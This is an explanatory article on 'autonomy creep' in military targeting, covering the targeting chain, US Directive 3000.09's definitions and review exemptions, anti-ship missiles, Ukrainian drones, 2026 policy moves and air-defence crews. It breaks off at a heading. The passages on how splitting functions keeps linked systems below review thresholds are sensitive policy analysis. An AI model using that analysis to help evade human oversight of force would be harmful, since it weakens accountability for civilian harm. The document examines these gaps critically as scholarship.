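# Autonomy creep in military systems: how automated steps classed as non-lethal combine with target recommendations

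## How a strike is put together and which part of it a limit on autonomy covers

Autonomy creep happens when machines gradually take on more of the work in a use of force without breaching the formal limit on autonomy. Weapons that can select and hit a target unaided, such as landmines and some anti-radar missiles, have existed for decades, and governments have discussed in Geneva for more than ten years whether to restrict them. Most definitions in that debate depend on whether a machine selects a target and engages it (applies force to it) with no further step by a person. But a strike also requires finding an object, identifying it, proposing it as a target and choosing a weapon. If machines take over these steps one by one while a person still gives the order to fire, the limit is not breached, even though the person may be deciding much less than before.

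"Autonomy creep" is a descriptive phrase with no legal force, and official texts appear not to use it. The nearest institutional wording comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), at whose *Expert Meeting* of March 2016 representatives of 20 states discussed increasing autonomy in the "critical functions" of weapons, by which the ICRC means selecting and attacking targets. That wording leaves out growing autonomy in the steps before a target is selected. A Russian magazine article, Эксперт's *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны* ("How artificial intelligence is changing the rules of war"), describes the wider process without naming it. In its account, people hand over one formerly human task after another, from spotting an object in a forest to drawing up a target list for the general staff, and the public hardly notices.

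### The targeting chain

The targeting chain is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. For targets that appear during an operation, the US Department of Defense (2018) lists the steps as find, fix, track, target and engage. The usual abbreviation, F2T2EA, adds "assess". Allies do not always divide the chain in the same way. In a reservation to the NATO (2016) targeting doctrine, Italy put positive identification, when someone confirms what the object is, inside the "fix" step, and only for targets that appear during an operation. It helps to split the broad "target" step into nomination, weapon assignment and authorisation, because software can do a great deal in nomination and weapon assignment but formally has no part in authorisation.

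Finding a target starts with data from satellites, drones and intercepted phone traffic. Software can scan this data for changes that no human team would have time to look for. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional strike built around technology already in use, such software flags twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. Programs called classifiers identify what the sensors pick up by sorting it into categories such as truck, tank or person. They can also sort people by allegiance. In the Airwars story, a program gives every resident a score from 1 to 10, and anyone who scores seven or above counts as a member of the enemy force, subject to an analyst's review. Whoever sets that threshold therefore makes much of the decision about who counts as an enemy before the analyst sees a name.

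Tracking keeps the target's location up to date. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a machine raises fewer concerns when it follows a target that a person has already identified than when it finds the target and leaves a person to follow it.

Nomination means proposing that a particular object or person be considered for attack. Software can produce such proposals in bulk, for instance by comparing a person's movements with those of people already under suspicion, and can rank them. Weapon assignment comes next, and planning software can compare the available weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition for a given target. Authorisation is a responsible human's decision that an attack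 may go ahead. Software can still prepare much of what that human reads before deciding, including the estimate of harm to civilians.

The next step is engagement, which need not involve lethal force. Jamming a radar, for example, is non-lethal force, meant to disable or disrupt. NATO defines a target as something against which "lethal or non-lethal capability can be employed", although the United States, whose own definition is narrower, reserved the right to follow its own doctrine. Lundgren and Wood add that lethality depends mostly on how a device is used, since high explosive may kill nobody if it hits an empty vehicle. Jamming a radar injures no one, but it may clear the way for a missile that does. The last step is assessment, in which software helps to judge the damage and so whether the target needs another strike.

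### Advising and acting

A decision-support system analyses data and offers information, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides. Under the US policy definition, which many others resemble, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. The same policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

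Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, find that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ mainly in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something intervenes. The same mistake in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. This supports the view that human approval is a real safeguard, since it gives somebody a chance to stop the mistake. However, decision support can be used in every phase of a mission, while an autonomous weapon operates only in its execution, and a program that ranks targets also influences which ones its user considers at all.

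A machine with a human in the loop waits for a human to act, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a human stops it. The American Patriot air-defence system can work either way. In manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it independently. The same hardware can therefore meet the definition of an autonomous weapon in one setting and not in the other. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category has to depend on how a force configures and uses it, including whether its software is connected to a weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that no universally accepted benchmark exists for deciding whether a given system is a fully autonomous weapon.

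Having a person in the loop guarantees little by itself. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) argues that the person must also understand the system, monitor it, be able to intervene and answer for the outcome. The paper also reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and degree of automation. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The public is therefore most uneasy about roughly the same uses that the legal definitions cover, and a chain of advisory and non-lethal steps avoids both the unease and the definitions.

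### An invented strike

In a hypothetical strike, a surveillance drone on patrol detects movement at the edge of its area and changes its own route to look. A classifier flags a vehicle in the video as a probable rocket carrier. Planning software takes the vehicle's position, assigns a launcher within range and drafts a strike plan, including a time and an estimate of civilians nearby. An officer reads and approves the plan, and the launcher fires.

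| Part | What it does | Selects the target? | Engages it? | Likely class if judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Re-tasks itself towards the movement | No | No | Unarmed surveillance |
| Classifier | Flags the vehicle | Proposes it | No | Decision support |
| Planning software | Assigns the launcher, drafts the plan | No, takes the vehicle as given | No | Decision support |
| Officer | Approves or refuses | Yes, by approving | Gives the order | Human authorisation |
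| Launcher | Fires at the approved position | No | Yes | Ordinary or semi-autonomous weapon |

No machine in the table both selects and engages targets. Component-by-component classification considers only what each linked system does by itself, not what the systems do together. No person took part in any step between the patrol and the draft plan, and if the army replaced the officer's approval with an automatic "yes", the same systems would together form an autonomous weapon system.

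Judging the chain as a whole would not settle the matter either, because the chain includes the officer who approves nominations. If approving a nomination counts as selecting a target, the chain is semi-autonomous and complies with the limit. There are therefore two separate disputes, over whether a reviewer should assess the steps separately or together and over whether approval counts as selection.

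*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case for naming each function separately. "AI" covers software that schedules aircraft maintenance, translates intercepted speech, nominates targets or steers a missile, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. For example, a face-recognition tool may have an ethnic bias, while a speech-analysis tool is more likely to have trouble with dialect. The paper argues that a missile that takes over its own guidance when jamming cuts the link to its operator raises mostly questions of reliability, whereas a program that nominates targets lets people offload the choice of who might die. On that account, the advisory program is the greater threat to human judgement, though only the missile comes close to the definition of an autonomous weapon.

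The table above follows their advice to name each function, but one can name every function correctly, find each one unobjectionable and still miss what the chain does. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, also recommend examining single capabilities, but they consider how those capabilities are linked as well. They write that it is difficult to determine when added components shift a system from "human controlled" to "autonomous", and that decision support may escape the rules on autonomous weapons even where its use leads to many more civilian deaths. As a starting point, they propose that developers keep a register for each system, recording every capability and how it should interact with the others. Such a register would at least show a reviewer how the capabilities are meant to combine, which naming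 the functions alone does not do.

### What remains for the officer

Whether approval amounts to selection depends on what the officer can do before giving it, which depends partly on time. Suppose four officers on an eight-hour shift share 200 nominations. Together they have 4 × 8 × 60 = 1,920 minutes, or 9.6 minutes per nomination. With 2,000 nominations, they have about 58 seconds for each. These figures assume no breaks, no other duties and one officer per file; if two officers have to examine every file, each has half the time. Every component has the same classification at 2,000 nominations as at 200, and the officers have the same formal power to refuse.

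Real operations have reached a similar scale. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran in early 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Four desks staffed around the clock would have had under six minutes for each of those targets, and less if the officers also had nominations to reject. The staffing is hypothetical, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that the campaign's commander, Adm. Brad Cooper, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans "will always make final decisions", two statements that can both be true.

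Next, the quality of what reaches the desk. Say that the drone's re-tasking, the classifier's label and the draft plan are each right 95% of the time and that their errors are independent. All three are then right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 of cases, or about 86%. Some 14% of files contain at least one error: about 29 files in 200, or 285 in 2,000. (An error need not mean a wrongful death. The software may merely have picked a poor launcher.)

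Errors are independent if an error in one step does not change the chance of an error in another, which is doubtful in a linked chain. If the drone's position data are wrong, the classifier may place the vehicle in the wrong yard, and the planner will then assign a launcher to that yard. An outdated map could cause errors in every step that uses it. Conn and colleagues call the spread of a fault from one component to the next a "domino effect" and say investigators have trouble tracing it because the dependencies are not always direct.

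Linked errors make a bad file harder for an officer to spot, though they do not necessarily make bad files more common. If each step is right 95% of the time overall, the share of files with all three steps right is between 85%, when the errors never fall on the same file, and 95%, when they always do. An isolated error may clash with the rest of the plan, but errors with a common source agree with one another. If three independent checks on the same fact are each wrong one time in 20, all three will be wrong together once in 8,000 cases. If they all rely on the same faulty sensor, that can happen once in 20 cases, and the officer sees three confirmations either way.

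The value of the approval therefore depends on how many flawed files the officers catch. If they catch four in five of the 285, 57 get through, and the approval is clearly more than a formality. If they catch one in five, 228 get through. The actual rate depends on how people treat machine advice under time pressure, and some of the best evidence on that comes from air-defence crews. The analyst in the Airwars story has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score.

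Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human-rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* goes further and argues that AI itself reaches the verdict, faster than anyone can question it. That is too strong as a general claim, because an officer with 9.6 minutes, a second source and the authority to refuse can question a good deal. It fits the 58-second case much better. The article also concludes that armed forces should redesign oversight rather than abandon it, which assumes that human review can still be useful.

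### How such a chain comes about

The same chain can come about in different ways. One possibility is that somebody deliberately divided the functions to keep each part below a rule's threshold and avoid a review. That accusation needs evidence of intent, such as an internal document or a witness. The fact that a chain stays within a rule does not prove that anyone designed it to avoid review.

Another explanation is unplanned accumulation. For example, an intelligence office buys a classifier to deal with a backlog of video. Two years later a different office buys planning software, and later someone connects the two because retyping coordinates wastes time. Each step has a sensible reason, but nobody decides whether to build the combined system. The word "creep" suits this history best, and the evidence for it is separate budgets and approvals with no review of the connected system.

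Or the rule may openly allow the automation. Its drafters may have meant to restrict one act and leave the rest free. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI named "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as an aim. A government that pursues a published aim by permitted means is not evading the rule, whatever one thinks of the aim. There is also a case for the automation. ARI, an American advocacy group, is alarmed by proposals to extend autonomous targeting into ground and urban warfare, but its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) grants that AI handles information at a scale and speed that no human team can match.

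Each case calls for a different response. Stricter enforcement helps against evasion, but only a change in the rule can withdraw a permission. Where automated steps accumulate, someone needs the duty to review the connected system.

Real cases can be compared using four questions that do not assume any of these histories. Secrecy will leave some answers incomplete.

1. What did the machines do by themselves? The answer has to name functions, such as re-tasking a sensor or ranking targets, since "the system used AI" tells a reader almost nothing.
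2. How did the people responsible class each part? A component may count as surveillance, decision support, non-lethal force or a weapon, and the label often determines which review applies.
3. What did the human still have to decide? This includes the time available, the information on the screen and whether a refusal was a practical option.
4. How did the rule deal with the combination? It may cover the linked chain, exempt it openly, or apply only to the parts.

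## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons and the source of the American definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), took effect in November 2012. The department replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, calls the new version the first major update.

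The directive is an internal policy, not a statute, so the department can revise it without asking Congress. Its stated purpose is to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack.

### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive only sets out when a system needs an extra level of review before development, according to Lawfare. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although people commonly believe it does one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text does not contain it either. A former official whose office rewrote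 the policy recalls in War on the Rocks that people misread it in opposite ways. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the rules prohibited them.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies to the weapon's design and does not oblige anyone to judge each target at the moment of attack. A commander can exercise the judgment earlier, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time window. The 2023 directive also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and an area that match its users' intentions, and otherwise to stop or get further input from an operator. This rule would be largely unnecessary if a person approved every shot.

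Neither version defines "appropriate". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. This reasoning has some merit. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to decide, while the planners of a strike on a building may have days, so no single minimum review time would suit both. The drawback is that, without a minimum, no review time clearly breaches the standard, even if an officer has 58 seconds per file.

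### What the definitions turn on

The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets" by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous system "is intended to only engage" the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A specific target group has to be a discrete set of objects, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. "A particular model of tank" does not qualify, so an operator who sends a weapon against any tank of that model has not selected a target.

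The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended to" do. A missile whose software could choose among ships might meet both definitions. If so, its owners' intention decides whether it goes to top officials for review, because the directive's flow chart exempts a weapon "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system".

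Two clauses partly constrain that intention. One requires the acquisition chief to ensure that departmental guidance calls for a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The other requires combatant commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

The semi-autonomous category also allows extensive automation. Weapons in this category may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and guide themselves to the target in the final phase, provided that "operator control is retained over the decision to select" the targets. These functions include most of the steps in the targeting chain that people worry about handing over to machines. The Pentagon has openly permitted this since 2012, so a programme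 that automates all of them and leaves selection to an operator follows the rule as written.

The Pentagon's definition depends heavily on the word "select". Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked of it: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The glossary of the 2012 directive defined target selection as the "determination" that a weapon should attack a particular target or group, which describes a decision. The 2023 directive changed "determination" to "identification", so that selection became the identification of a target "for engagement", and identifying things is what a classifier does. The directive gives no reason for the change, which may have been only editorial, but the new wording makes it harder to draw the boundary between a machine's proposal and a person's choice. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* calls the American definition more realistic than those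 of some other states, "if nonspecific", which seems about right.

### The senior review and the weapons exempt from it

Autonomous weapons outside the listed exemptions need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, so the term excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

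The reviewers examine how the weapon will be used as well as its hardware. At the first review, they verify that the design leaves room for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that plans for testing exist. At the second, they look at training, the operator's interface and the test results, and check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment, "data inputs, and use". Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. These reviews are in addition to the ordinary weapons review (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

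The exemptions changed between the two versions.

| Exempt use | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt; if on an unmanned platform, must not choose new targets by itself when communications fail | Exempt if no mode of operation is intended to be autonomous; no clause on lost communications |
| Supervised local defence of staffed bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack | Exempt, but may not select humans as targets | Exempt against materiel only; the weapon may be networked and stand somewhere else |
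| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not listed | Exempt against materiel only |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt, "such as some forms of electronic attack" | Exempt; no example given |

The exemption for non-lethal force, which matters most for jammers, applies only if the force is also non-kinetic and the target is "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. An autonomous weapon that fired rubber bullets at a crowd would still need senior review.

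An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. Its makers must still test it, design it to allow human judgment and submit it for legal review. None of the directive's requirements apply to the systems it excludes altogether. Both versions exclude cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines, and in 2023 the department added "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The addition may only state the obvious, but for a chain of linked systems it is one of the most important lines in the document. It confirms that the requirements don't apply to software that is not part of a weapon system, however much that software contributes to an attack.

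The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review requirement "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

It is unclear how often weapons go through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the department had waived them. The first explanation is quite plausible, since a programme that stays semi-autonomous or defensive is exempt from the review.

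Tan adds that the natural reading of the policy is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. He knows of no report to the contrary, but also of no direct statement from the department. He also mentions reported projects that could eventually produce such weapons, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

The organisation that wants a weapon first decides whether it needs review. Under the 2023 directive, a working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a system needs senior approval, but it does so "when requested" by the service or agency concerned.

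### The linked chain under the directive

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the surveillance drone in the hypothetical strike. Whether it covers the classifier and the planning software is less clear. They fall under the directive only if they are part of a "weapon system", and the 2023 directive refers readers to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms for the definition of that term.

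Editions of that dictionary before the revision define a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, personnel and services needed to make them self-sufficient. Under that wording, whether the classifier is part of the weapon system would depend on whether the launcher can work without it. The classifier looks like part of the system if the launcher takes its targets only from the classifier, but like a separate product if the launcher accepts coordinates from any source, including a voice on the radio. A nomination program that serves a dozen kinds of weapon is therefore less likely to count as part of any of them than a program that serves one, even though it influences far more attacks.

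Some clauses favour a wider reading. The directive includes "cuing potential targets to operators" among a weapon system's engagement-related functions. Senior reviewers must consider a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" as well as its design, and the monitoring duty extends to its data inputs, which would include target nominations from elsewhere. But the senior reviewers' duties apply only once a weapon is before them. No clause covers a program in a headquarters that sends nominations to several weapons, each of which is exempt.

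The second problem is whether the officer's approval counts as selecting the target. If it does, the chain is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If it does not, because the machine has already selected the target, the chain would fit neither definition. It would not be autonomous, because the approval is a "further intervention by an operator", and it would not be semi-autonomous, because no operator selected the target. Since the rules on testing and human judgment apply to those two categories, the chain would face fewer requirements than an ordinary homing missile.

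The drafters can hardly have wanted that, which is the best textual argument for treating approval as selection. The 2012 wording also supports this reading, because an officer who approves a strike does determine that the target is to be engaged. The word "identification" fits less well, since it is doubtful that an officer who confirms a classifier's label in under a minute has identified anything, even though he or she has authorised something. However, the tasks open to machines include identifying "potential targets", and the word "potential" suggests that an object becomes a target only when an operator picks it.

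The directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". If the nomination software is not part of a weapon system, an officer who works only with that software is not obviously an operator, and the launcher crew who receive the coordinates would have to be the ones who select the targets. A Pentagon lawyer would probably approve the arrangement anyway. Still, it is hard to leave the software out of the weapon system and also rely on its user as the human who makes the chain lawful under the policy.

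The directive sets some requirements for the quality of human approval. The interface must support "informed and appropriate decisions" and show clearly which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. A chain in which officers cannot see why the software flagged a vehicle would be hard to reconcile with these clauses. But the directive sets no minimum time per decision and no limit on nominations per officer, and it does not require a record of how often officers refuse. Human approval can therefore be a real safeguard under this policy, but little in the policy would help establish whether it is working as one.

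The third problem is change over time, which is how autonomy accumulates without being planned. The 2023 directive requires a new senior review when someone makes a non-autonomous weapon autonomous, or when an approved autonomous weapon changes so much that its approval no longer covers it, because its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ". The directive does not specify how large a difference counts as substantial.

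A semi-autonomous weapon that remains semi-autonomous meets neither condition. An army could replace its classifier, connect it directly to the planning software and increase the number of nominations from 200 to 2,000 a shift, and nothing would prompt the senior officials to review the changes.

The testing requirement covers more than the senior review does. The Congressional Research Service reads the policy as requiring a system to be tested again after any change to its operating state, for example through machine learning. The policy's wording is a little softer, since the extra tests take place "as directed by" the Pentagon's director of operational testing. That office may have less capacity to direct them, because this year's budget request proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*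 (2026). The requirement applies only to weapon systems, so it covers the classifier only if the classifier is part of one.

The directive ought to clearly cover a chain from which the officer has been removed. If the software is part of the weapon system, the chain can select and engage targets without further intervention, and the senior review applies. If the software is not part of it, a fully automatic chain would contain no autonomous weapon, because the launcher doesn't select targets and the software doesn't engage them. That result is absurd, since the policy should apply most strongly to such a chain. It seems safer to read "weapon system" as covering nomination software, at least where a direct connection lets it trigger the weapon. That reading still leaves out the more usual chain, in which a person stands between the software and the weapon.

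### Gubrud's objection and the anti-ship missile

Mark Gubrud, a physicist and an early critic of the directive, has argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the semi-autonomous category is a loophole that lets the Pentagon build weapons that find and choose their own targets, then avoid the review by calling them semi-autonomous. His main example is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), an American missile that uses its own sensors to locate and recognise an enemy ship at the end of a long flight, even if jamming has cut it off from outside data.

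The 2023 directive classes homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures "to maximize the probability" that the only targets in view are the ones an operator selected. An anti-ship missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose, covers a patch of sea when it switches on. If the crew have planned well, the chosen ship is the only one in that patch. The missile therefore counts as semi-autonomous because of the crew's planning. If they fired the same missile carelessly, several ships might be in view, and the missile itself would have to select among them.

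Distance makes the planning harder. If a missile needs half an hour to arrive and the ship can make 30 knots, the ship may by then be anywhere within 15 nautical miles (about 28 km) of where the operator last saw it, a circle of roughly 2,400 square kilometres. Updates in flight would shrink the circle, but LRASM is meant to work without them. The circle may also contain other warships or a ferry. The operator chose one ship, but which ship the missile hits depends on how its software matches sensor data with a stored description. Gubrud argues that this matching is a selection, whatever the policy calls it.

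Defenders of the category define autonomy more narrowly. The Council on Foreign Relations, in a piece that supports updating the policy and is not a reply to Gubrud, treats "independent target selection and pursuit" as what defines an autonomous weapon. This excludes fire-and-forget bombs and loitering munitions that circle until the right moment to hit a target "designated by a person". For LRASM, the defence is that a person decided which ship to sink and the missile only has to find it. If recognising a designated ship counted as selecting it, many older homing weapons would also be autonomous, and the review would no longer distinguish between weapons.

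This defence works as long as the operator really has a particular ship in mind. The ban on selecting by type supports it somewhat, since an order to sink any frigate of a certain class would make the missile count as autonomous. Gubrud's argument is stronger on what an outsider can check, because the hardware and probably much of the software would be the same in both cases, and the difference lies in the crew's orders and intentions. Still, since the department wrote this into the definition and published it, it may be better described as a permission with unclear limits than as a "loophole".

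Tan gives a borderline example. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm is still attacking a specific target group if it searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks such a search arguably breaks the chain of human judgment, and that it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target should be held responsible for an unlawful strike.

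### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

The directive binds neither Ukraine nor Russia, but its definitions can still be applied to their drones, which test the category at a much shorter range. In many drones in the war in Ukraine, AI takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). AI takes over because of jamming. The former official in War on the Rocks writes that electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems, and that the war has shown why forces need AI-enabled weapons.

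In the simplest version, a pilot watching the video feed marks a vehicle, the link drops, and the software keeps the drone pointed at that vehicle until it hits. At 100 km/h, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. This closely matches the "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets" that the directive lists as semi-autonomous, and the label fits because the pilot found the vehicle, looked at it and chose it. Far less of the decision is automated than in a headquarters where an officer approves target nominations all day, even though nobody steers the drone as it flies into its target.

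Small software changes can alter the drone's classification. Suppose the vehicle passes behind a barn and the drone picks up a different one on the other side. Nobody intended that, so the drone remains semi-autonomous and the mistake is an unintended engagement, to be addressed through testing. Now suppose the developers notice how often targets disappear and add a fallback that makes the drone look for another vehicle of the same type when it loses the first. The 2012 directive expressly ruled this out for exempt weapons on unmanned platforms when communications fail. The 2023 version has no such sentence, but the outcome should be the same, because the developers intend the drone to choose its own target in this mode. The whole drone then loses its exemption, but only if someone describes the fallback as a mode of operation rather than a reliability improvement.

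If a pilot skips the first step and sends the drone to attack any armoured vehicle beyond a certain treeline, the drone is autonomous from the start. The same airframe could fly all these missions in a week. The category's distinctions between them are sensible and give the right answer in the common case, but they rest on settings and intentions that can change with a software update. That is a good reason to want the written record that the directive requires for exempt weapons, and to have someone outside the programme read it.

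### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which deals mostly with adopting AI faster in national security and with the conduct of contractors. Section 3(a) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of it. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and follow the memorandum's general policy, under which agencies should remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adopt only AI that is reliable and controllable.

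The memorandum does not mention the standard of appropriate human judgment. The nearest term it defines is "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person who monitors and corrects a system is on the loop, so a directive based on that term alone could require less than the present one appears to. But section 3(a) does not require the Pentagon to drop the older standard.

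Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the danger if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

Tan, writing in *Just Security* in July, wanted the Pentagon to use the opportunity to repair the definitions. Besides a tighter definition of the specific target group, he asked for the policy to cover what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. He also noted that autonomy may in future lie mainly outside the individual "weapon system", because single weapons could become parts of a larger mesh of connected platforms. This is the problem of the linked chain, and the invented strike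 suggests that it could already arise. Tan proposes no wording to close the gap. A workable clause would have to define when a connection between two systems makes them one system for review.

Congress was working on its own versions. The Arms Control Association reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. The draft would spell out parts of the judgment standard by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of its "target selection data and logic". Those records would help with the distinctions that now depend on intentions. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators (Coons and Reed, 2026). That bill's opening lines give "maximizing autonomy" as one of its aims,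 so it is not an attempt at a ban.

The House text comes closer to covering the software that nominates targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the text would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The text names target development, weaponeering (the choice of munition) and engagement recommendation. Because it defines the software by its influence on a decision, the guidelines would apply whether or not a program belongs to a weapon system. But guidelines are much weaker than a review by three senior officials, and the Pentagon's record with softer rules is mixed.

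In October the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which Alissa Czyz, the review's director, said was different from a binding instruction. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

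The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No public report of a revised directive had appeared by early December, so the definitions of January 2023 still seem to be in force. Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for issuing guidance to the forces, talking with Congress and choosing a commander. The command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists do not include a new version of Directive 3000.09.

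## Air defence: machines that prepare the shot and crews that approve it

Decades before armies used software to propose targets on land, air-defence crews were approving shots that machines had prepared. The US directive exempts much of this supervised defence from senior review. The two best documented systems are Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, the US Army's missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft that posed no threat, and the official inquiries describe in unusual detail what the machines displayed and how people acted on it.

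### From radar echo to launch

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) explains that the basic method of automatic air defence has changed little since American engineers built the first such system during the Second World War. A radar sends out radio signals and detects objects from the reflections. A computer then follows each object as a numbered "track" with a position, course and speed.

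Air defence systems classify objects mostly by how they move. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships at short range, calculates whether an object is approaching, whether it is on course to hit the ship and whether its speed falls within set limits. These checks don't identify the object, so the system can classify an aircraft as a missile if it flies like one.

Larger systems add an "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. IFF can only confirm friends, because an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

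Next, the computer ranks the threats. A short-range gun usually targets the most imminent one, while a missile-defence system may predict where each rocket will land and ignore those that will do no harm. The computer then matches an interceptor to the chosen target, which leaves only the decision to fire.

Crews can run these systems in the loop, approving each launch, or on the loop, with only a veto. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles, and that the choice of mode for Patriot depends on the threat and the circumstances. Moving from approval to veto greatly changes the operator's job when the machine is fast. Rapier, a British system, takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. An operator with a veto would have to notice a mistake, understand it and stop the launch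 in that time.

### Why states accepted it

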